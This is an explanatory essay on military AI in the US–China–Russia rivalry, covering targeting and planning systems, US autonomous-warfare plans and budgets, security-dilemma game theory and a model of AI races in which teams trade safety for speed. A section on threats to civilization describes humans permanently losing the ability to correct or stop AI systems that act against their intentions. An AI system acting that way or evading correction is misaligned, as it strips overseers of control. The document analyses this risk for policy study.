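# Military AI in the rivalry between great powers and the threat it poses to civilization

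## Military AI and the rivalry between the great powers

Military AI is machine-learning software that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations or the control of weapons. This kind of software learns its rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled aerial photographs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The United States, China and Russia are all building it. All three have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China are competing to lead the international order. Some researchers think this combination endangers civilization. Judging that claim requires care because people in the debate use "autonomous", "superintelligence" and even "threat to civilization" to mean quite different things.

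### What armed forces use AI for

By 2017 the US military was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts could make sense of. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan therefore helped to create Project Maven, the oldest of the large programmes, which brought in Silicon Valley companies to write software that sorts images. Google joined but left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over in 2019, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a reprint of a long New York Times report. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes as a platform that fuses sensor data and detects objects in real time. Such software is called a decision-support system when it also recommends targets or courses of action to a human who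 decides.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The example US officials cite most readily is the Russian Lancet, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. Human pilots steered the early versions. Two anonymous US officials told the New York Times that Russia is now building Lancets that pick targets on their own, which would make them autonomous weapons, but neither official published any evidence.

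Armed forces disclose the least about cyber operations, so the best public example is defensive. In 2025 a team led from Georgia Tech won a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with Atlantis, a system that combines language models with older automated testing methods to find and repair software flaws. Finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, so the same capability is useful to attackers.

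Planning with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is the newest use. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announces a set of software agents in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It doesn't specify the type of model the agents use, but it credits "frontier AI companies", whose main products are language models, so it is reasonable to infer, though not confirmed, that the agents use one.

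### Who makes the decision

Engineers and lawyers classify these systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in its automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. These labels describe formal arrangements, so a supervisor who has only two seconds to object still counts as on the loop, even though that supervision probably makes little difference.

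An AI-guided drone is therefore not necessarily an autonomous weapon. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a screen and locks the drone onto it, and then jamming cuts the radio link. Image-recognition software steers the drone over the last stretch, but a person chose the target. An autonomous weapon can also use hardly any AI. Israel's Harpy, designed before the present wave of AI, meets the definition because it flies over an area and dives at any radar that is switched on.

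*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that focusing on the drone is already out of date, because software that commands many weapons can fuse sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike. Under its definition, that software is itself an autonomous weapons system, whichever weapons it commands. This seems logically right, but it complicates the other categories, because a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon once someone removes the approval step, with no new hardware for an outsider to notice.

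US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, but according to The Cipher Brief, it bars the use of lethal ones without a senior official's approval. The official approves the weapon, and the rule does not require a person to approve each shot.

### Rivalry and the theory of power transition

Hegemonic rivalry is a contest between a leading state and a challenger over who sets the terms of the international order, including whose currency and alliances dominate and whose rules govern trade and technology. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski gave the best-known account of why such contests are dangerous in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that a dominant state builds an order that suits itself. Another state then grows faster, mostly for domestic reasons such as industrialisation, and if it is dissatisfied with the order, it will want to change it. While the gap in power is wide, the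 challenger cannot win a fight and the leader has no need to start one. As the two near parity, the challenger begins to think it could win, and the leader begins to think its position will only get worse. Organski therefore saw an even balance of power as dangerous, contrary to the older idea that it keeps the peace.

The political scientist Graham Allison later made a version of the idea famous as the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Critics reply that there have been only a handful of such transitions, and that the result depends a good deal on which ones are counted. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them. Nuclear weapons would also make a war between leader and challenger far more destructive than any in Organski's historical cases. The theory is best read as claiming that these transitions make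 war more likely, without predicting whether or when one will occur.

China is the challenger in this scheme. Russia fits it poorly because its economy is far too small to overtake that of the United States, but it has a nuclear arsenal comparable in size to the American one and a war in which it can test new weapons.

AI complicates Organski's theory because military AI is hard to measure. The states he described could see a transition coming, since population and industrial output change slowly and anyone can count them. Agents of the three powers now watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals to guess who is ahead in military AI, The Indian Express reported, but no one is sure. Leaders nevertheless talk as if the stakes were total. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and in 2024 Xi Jinping called technology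 the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. These conditions encourage a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so that they arm in turn.

Not everyone sees the rivalry in military AI as an arms race. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, compared AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed every army without anyone speaking of an electricity arms race. The comparison fits payroll software and image sorting, but it fits less well when one side builds drones because the other side paraded them.

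### The United States: strategy, command and money

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memorandum that guides American military AI, one of three he issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and sets out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum orders that troops get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", a demand central to the department's later dispute with the company Anthropic.

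The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects" for carrying out the strategy, including Agent Network. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to try out ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours, not years". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, while Enterprise Agents automates office work. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", a description too vague for an outsider to tell what the project involves. The public list is incomplete, since Hegseth's memorandum refers to further initiatives in classified annexes.

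The second large step came on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have a target date of 1 October 2027 and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the power over buying and careers that the Army or Navy has. The United States has 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from all the services in a region or for a function, and last added one in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Hegseth cited Ukraine to argue that a system that adapts quickly wins, rather than any single type of drone.

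The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A small team named Project Agincourt is preparing it. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending President Trump a nominee for commander, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent also wrote that a new command of this kind needs authorisation in statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says instead that the president may create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. This second reading looks sounder because it rests on a named provision of the US Code and on the precedent of Space Command. Without its own budget, the command would have to persuade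 the existing services to spend theirs.

Congress is divided. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill contains a similar command under another name, Greenberg Traurig's lawyers note, while Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* points to doubts at the head of the House committee. (A regional headquarters has already taken the name for a body of its own, as U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) records. The two are easy to confuse.)

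The sums are large, but most of the money has only been requested. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million or so the group had previously received. Including all other drone and counter-drone spending brings the request to nearly $74 billion, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That is about a twentieth of the $1.5 trillion Trump wants for defence overall. In April 2026 the New York Times gave a much lower figure of just over $13 billion for autonomous systems, which appears to refer to the previous year's request.

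The $54 billion for American autonomous warfare is a request that Congress has not approved, so it can't yet be counted as spending. The new command's start-up money depends on a special budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). By the end of November, Republicans expected the $350 billion bill to stall before Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*).

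Since autumn 2026 US officials have also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In AI research, the word means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. At Quantico Hegseth credited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of cheap precision weapons, and he must have meant existing AI. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, promised in November to "aggressively pursue super intelligence". The leaders of Project Agincourt count "our lead in super intelligence" as one of the country's two great strengths, as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. A Chinese analyst who assumes the research meaning could conclude that the Pentagon is claiming a lead in machines that would outthink every human being, a much more alarming claim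 than a lead in drones.

### China and Russia: displays, doctrine and officials' claims

Chinese strategists divide modern military history into stages. Armies first mechanised, then "informatized" by linking their forces through networks, and are now starting to "intelligentize", which means putting AI into command, weapons and logistics together. The Chinese government adopted this language in its 2019 defence white paper, which described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. The doctrine resembles the American idea of an AI-first force. Under both, the side that completes the cycle of seeing, deciding and striking faster should win. To build such a force, Beijing has pushed private technology firms into military work under a policy called civil-military fusion, using financial incentives where Washington uses contracts.

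The public evidence for Chinese progress consists largely of displays. In 2016 a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, attended by Putin and Kim Jong Un, Chinese forces showed several models of drone built to fly into battle alongside piloted fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft was lagging, three unnamed US officials told the New York Times (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, *US, China race to build AI weapons*). US officials pressed domestic companies to catch up, and in March 2026 the start-up Anduril began producing a comparable drone in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

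A parade is weak evidence of autonomy, though. It proves that an airframe exists, but observers cannot tell from it how well the software flies the aircraft or whether it could choose a target in combat. Frenkel and colleagues rely on two US officials for the more worrying claim that China is developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. The officials may well be right, but their government requested a 240-fold increase in one autonomy budget that same year, so it has reasons to see a gap. China publishes no figure for its military AI spending. Some researchers estimate that it is comparable to US spending, but the budget is classified, so the estimate is uncertain.

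Of the great powers, Russia has the longest record of missing its goals for military autonomy. In 2014 its planners aimed to make 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. When its army tried out an armed unmanned vehicle in Syria in 2018, the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine advanced Russia's autonomous weapons more than the planners had, because engineers could revise a weapon month by month in response to its use at the front. As a result, the Lancet developed from a piloted drone into one with autonomous targeting features. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that Russia had created a specialised command for unmanned warfare to hunt artillery and supply hubs behind the front, and that the advantage lay more in the organisation than in the technology. Six months later Hegseth made much the same argument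 for an American command. Analysts say that Moscow has invested in drones and autonomy, but they offer no reliable total.

### Three meanings of a threat to civilization

A civilizational threat is a danger of global collapse, human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. These are separate claims made by different people, and evidence for one may not support the others.

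Collapse means that the systems that feed and govern most people fail across the world, leaving survivors to rebuild. Scientists who study nuclear war argue that it could cause such a collapse. In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and their co-authors argued that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet, and later researchers have estimated the possible effects on harvests. AI could help start such a war or make it harder to stop. Weapons that have existed for decades would do the killing, and no great leap in AI is necessary.

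Most scholars of nuclear war do not predict that it would kill everyone. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction come mainly from AI researchers and executives. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. They had very capable future systems in mind, and the statement did not address whether drone swarms or targeting programs make extinction more likely.

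Permanent loss of control is the least familiar of the three, because everyone might survive it. Humans lose control when they can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warned in the journal *Science* in 2024 that this loss could be irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), classes an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects with extinction, arguing that no later generation could repair either.

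Military programmes bear more directly on this danger than on extinction in general, because they deliberately connect AI to weapons and command networks, and do so under time pressure. Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its makers intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was accepting some risk of systems that do not do as they are told. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and he did not define it.

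## Why rivals build weapons that both might prefer to do without

Hegseth's view that moving slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" only makes sense if a rival is moving too. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington, and then both governments build systems that neither fully trusts. This can happen even if neither wants a war or the weapons themselves. Political scientists worked out this logic for armies, fleets and nuclear missiles long before the current wave of AI, and much of it applies to AI as well.

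### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each state worries about attack and acquires power to escape the power of others. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first state more reason to worry. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". Uncertainty about the neighbours is enough to start it, even when no state is an aggressor.

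Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated the dilemma with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. Jervis then asked, "why are we not all dead?" A large part of his answer is that the dilemma is much weaker in some periods than in others, depending on two features of the weapons of the day.

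One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to hold one's own. Jervis suggested asking how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, an extra $100 million from the rival calls for $50 million in reply, the rival answers with $25 million, and the build-up fades out after about $200 million in all. If it takes $1.20, each round is larger than the last. An advantage for attack also tempts both sides to strike first in a crisis.

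The other feature is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds them alarms few people, while a state that buys heavy mobile guns gives warning of its plans. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that the difference depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis conceded that many weapons are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. He still thought that some cases were clear enough to matter.

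Jervis described four possible worlds, based on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones. The "doubly dangerous" world is one where attack has the advantage and all arms look alike, because even a contented state then has to arm like an aggressor. Europe before 1914 came close to this. When arms look alike but defence has the advantage, as in most of history, the security dilemma exists but careful governments can manage it. When attack has the advantage but offensive arms are recognisable, peaceful states can avoid threatening one another and at least get warning of an aggressor. In the "doubly stable" world, defence has the advantage and offensive arms are recognisable.

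Governments act on what they believe about a weapon, and they can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. That belief helped start the war, in which trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

Strong defences do not automatically produce trust either. When defence has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states both buy defensive arms, so buying them reveals little about a state's aims. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Evan Montgomery (2006) argues that a state must then make large concessions to show its good intentions. He thinks states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

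### Which of these worlds AI belongs to

Nobody knows yet whether military AI favours attack or defence. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones have made advancing very dangerous. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, an opinion piece by the film-maker and political scientist Charles Ferguson (2026), describes the front there as a "grey zone" about 20 miles wide in which soldiers often survive only minutes. That seems to give defence a strong advantage. However, Ferguson also argues that the United States could have attacked Iran with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, finding and destroying its weapons depots and launch sites. This example is hypothetical, but it suggests that the answer may differ between a front line and a coast full of fixed targets.

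The dollar test also gives a mixed result. Ferguson notes that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. This favours the side with cheap drones, which may be the attacker in one battle and the defender in the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the views of other analysts, who fear that more advanced AI will favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to thwart some of the most feared uses of AI, such as hunting an enemy's missile submarines.

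The answer to Jervis's other question, whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, is clearer and worse. Image-recognition software that guides a drone into an incoming drone can, with different training data, guide it into a barracks. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that even the people who test AI systems measure their abilities imprecisely. Ferguson adds that a government can easily hide or falsify software and training data.

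Foreign analysts can still count large drones on an airfield and see data centres from space. A short-range gun bolted to the roof of a base is fairly good evidence of defensive intent, whatever software runs it. But data centres also serve banks and film studios, and a drone's range does not reveal whether it can choose its own targets. Military AI is therefore a case where offensive and defensive arms look alike, and rivals can escape the "doubly dangerous" world only if defence turns out to have the advantage. Cautious planners will not assume that it does, just as planners in 1914 did not.

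### A worked example with two states

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would be no worse off than before apart from the good deal of money it had spent. Nicholson therefore leaned towards building. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

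A small payoff table can restore the missing option. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to show restraint or arm, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers only show how much each state likes an outcome, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will restrain itself. Restraint gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Arming gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/2. Jervis calls this pattern a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter must decide whether to trust the others or run after a rabbit.

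With these payoffs, reassurance works because both states like mutual restraint best. If A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint rises from 0.4 to 0.6, A's best choice changes from arming to restraint. Visits, notifications and careful speeches can all raise that estimate. Careless speeches lower it, so it matters if Chinese analysts misunderstand what American officials mean by a lead in "super intelligence".

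Suppose that restraining alone is much worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 1. The average payoff from restraint becomes 6p − 2, and restraint is the better choice only if p is above 0.8. A government that is 70% confident that its rival will show restraint would have restrained itself before and will now arm, even though neither side has become more hostile. In general, if restraining alone has a payoff of x, the threshold is (2 − x)/(3 − x). If x is −97, because leaders believe that a rival's lead in AI would be decisive, they need to be 99% sure of the rival's restraint, and hardly any government is that sure.

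Reassurance alone is unlikely to be enough here, and the more promising policy is to limit the harm a state suffers if its trust proves misplaced. It can protect its networks, disperse its forces, or keep enough engineers and factories to catch up quickly if the other side cheats. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. He cited the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which was at least as much about how harmful a Soviet lead would be as about the Russians themselves. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was strong enough to survive such a lead, while its advocates thought it would make catastrophe almost certain.

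In the last variation, a state would rather dominate its rival than live in mutual restraint, so the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5. The payoff for restraining alone returns to 1. Arming gives 2 + 3p and restraint gives 1 + 3p, so arming is better by 1 whatever p is. The result is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both states arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 from mutual restraint. Promises don't help, because a state does better by arming even if it fully trusts its rival to show restraint. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through a penalty that lowers the payoff for arming alone back to 3.

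The future can act as such a penalty if the states face the same choice year after year. Suppose that A values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, and that both states will arm for good once either discovers cheating. If B discovers it within a year, A gets 5 once and then 2 every year, instead of 4 every year. Cheating doesn't pay as long as d is at least 1/3, which is not demanding. But if discovery takes k years, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1/3. With a delay of five years d must be at least 0.80, so even a fairly patient government may cheat. Concealed software is dangerous in this respect because it lengthens k. (Whether inspectors could shorten it is a question for the discussion of agreements.)

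No one can directly observe the real payoffs of the United States and China. American documents use the word "dominance", which sounds like a preference for arming while the rival does not, but American officials would probably say that they only fear falling behind. The distinction matters, but if even one state has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both will arm. That state will arm whatever its rival does, so the rival's best reply is to arm as well.

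### What a race does to safety

In these examples a state chooses whether to arm, but it can also choose how carefully to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models this second choice for several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

In this model of a race, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters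 compared with risk-taking, because dropping every precaution raises c − s by only 1. That gain outweighs any difference in capability when μ is 0.5 but matters little when μ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is seε/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it already had a 1/n chance of doing, so its expected loss is ε/n. The two are equal when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), and it falls to zero when μ reaches en.

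If each of the n teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. If the maximum possible capability μ is below en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. If μ is above that, the probability is (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)μ^n].

If everyone knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake. It compares this with the payoff of s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win, and gives up when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] for μ below e. For larger μ, it is higher by (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n].

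Some values calculated from these formulas show how the probability of disaster moves.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

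This seems to make the opacity of AI an advantage, but the claim needs a large qualification when applied to real governments.

The teams in the model know the range of possible capabilities and treat every value in it as equally likely. Governments that cannot see a rival's software tend to assume the worst plausible case, so they behave more as if they had learned that the rival is close behind.

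The model also fits a race for superintelligence better than a race for drones. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that a disaster ruins everyone equally, which is roughly what people fear about superintelligence. But the second country to field a good drone still has a useful weapon, and a drone that attacks the wrong people does most of its harm near where it was launched or aimed. The temptation to treat precautions as lost time exists in both races. Hegseth's treatment of testing as a possible blocker is consistent with that temptation, although it doesn't show how much safety the department has given up.

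### Is there an arms race at all?

Political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that build up their militaries unusually fast in response to each other. Two states that modernise their armies for reasons other than their rivalry are not in an arms race, even if they buy the same weapons.

Military spending on AI has grown fast enough to look like a race, though the amounts looked small until recently. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, gives an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. It also gives a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028, which implies growth of about a third each year after 2023. The 2023 amount was less than half a percent of the roughly $2.4 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces that year.

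The American budget request for 2027 weakens that reassurance. It includes $54 billion for autonomous warfare, more than the forecast for the whole world in 2028. The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing, since the request covers airframes and factories as well as software. Still, the increase is too steep to be routine modernisation.

There is also evidence that the rivals react to each other, though most of it comes from one side. American officials pressed companies to build drones faster after they saw the Chinese parade of September 2025. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) judges that "arms race dynamics are already observable" and points to an exchange of knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The paper argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up the competition because they show everyone which AI weapons work.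 Russia's improvements to the Lancet in Ukraine and Hegseth's use of that war to justify a new command fit this mechanism well.

The strongest doubts are about whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

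Public silence is only moderate evidence, because a government racing in secret would also keep quiet. More importantly, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about superintelligence, not military AI in general. China could be building AI weapons in earnest, as its doctrine and parades suggest, while showing little interest in superintelligence.

Ferguson, arguing the other side, thinks that AI is changing the balance of military power, that China stands to gain the most, and that the United States must rebuild its forces around drones or fall behind. China's manufacturing lead is a serious point in his favour. He expects Chinese firms to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, against an American plan for 300,000 military drones by 2027. But his Chinese figure comes from a source on DJI, a company best known for camera drones, so it is a better measure of what China could produce in a war than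 of what its army is now preparing. American planners still have to take that capacity seriously.

The available evidence indicates that the United States and China are competing in military AI and that the United States has visibly reacted to Chinese displays, but it does not prove that both are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. In the worked example, each such speech lowers China's estimate of p, and China can cross the threshold even if what it wants stays the same.

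### Who gains from a race at home

The analysis so far treats each state as a single person weighing outcomes, but in practice some people inside a state gain from arming whatever the rival does. Jervis noted that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. If arming brings a domestic bonus of 0.6 (contracts, jobs or careers) in the first version of the example, the threshold for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A bonus of 1 removes the case for restraint.

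Those who stand to gain may also engage in threat inflation, presenting a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence warrants. Rendall and colleagues suspect this in the American debate, where the technology industry does much of the lobbying. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit this description, since they know more about their own models than the officials who regulate them, and talk of China helps them argue against regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

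The companies have also moved closer to the armed forces. According to the Belfer Center paper, Google, Meta and OpenAI first banned military use of their models and later lifted the ban, and the US Army has given senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir posts in a new unit, Detachment 201. None of this proves that the warnings are false, since a contractor can profit from a threat and still be right about it. Rendall and colleagues themselves accept that some people who promote the race story believe it.

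Industry also pushes in different directions. Ferguson complains that technology firms have weakened American controls on exports to China, which means some of them would rather sell to the rival than slow it down. He also blames established contractors and military institutions for clinging to crewed ships, tanks and aircraft. If he is right, established arms makers have slowed the AI build-up that newer firms promote.

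The armed services also compete with each other. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and the Air Force would operate most of the missiles built in reply. Army and Navy analysts gave much lower estimates. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could create a similar contest over money, in which each service can cite China to justify its budget, though this prediction rests only on the older case.

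In 1961, satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap by showing that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in place and that the United States was well ahead. Analysts could correct the inflated estimates because missiles need launch sites that a camera can find. Exaggerated claims about Chinese targeting software are much less likely to be corrected this way, because photographs don't show what software can do.

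## How trade conflict and chip controls feed military competition

A government can try to withhold the chips that a rival's targeting software runs on, even though it cannot photograph the software itself. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which of these chips China may buy. China has responded by limiting exports of minerals that American factories need, including weapons factories.

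Most of these goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, which is how a trade dispute adds to the security dilemma. Suppose state A stops selling a chip to state B because B's army could use it. The same chip could train translation software or help a drug company, so B loses civilian business too, and its leaders may suspect that this was the aim. B then funds its own chip factories and withholds a mineral that A's arms makers need. Officials in A take this as proof that B was always a dangerous supplier and tighten the controls. After a few rounds, neither side expects much from future trade, so each has less to lose from a conflict.

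### Why trade can restrain rivals or provoke them

Much of world trade passes through a few hubs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, studied the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. They argue that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"), if its domestic institutions can use that power. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea in terms of a "bargaining advantage". This definition fits chip controls well, since American presidents have both tightened them and offered to relax them.

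Scholars have long disagreed about whether such dependence makes war more or less likely. As Jack Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, liberals think that trade promotes peace because war would cost both sides their business, while realists think that dependence is a vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the book Snyder reviews, tries to reconcile these views by considering what states expect from future trade. Copeland argues that dependence gives a state good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to stay open, but a reason to fight if it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

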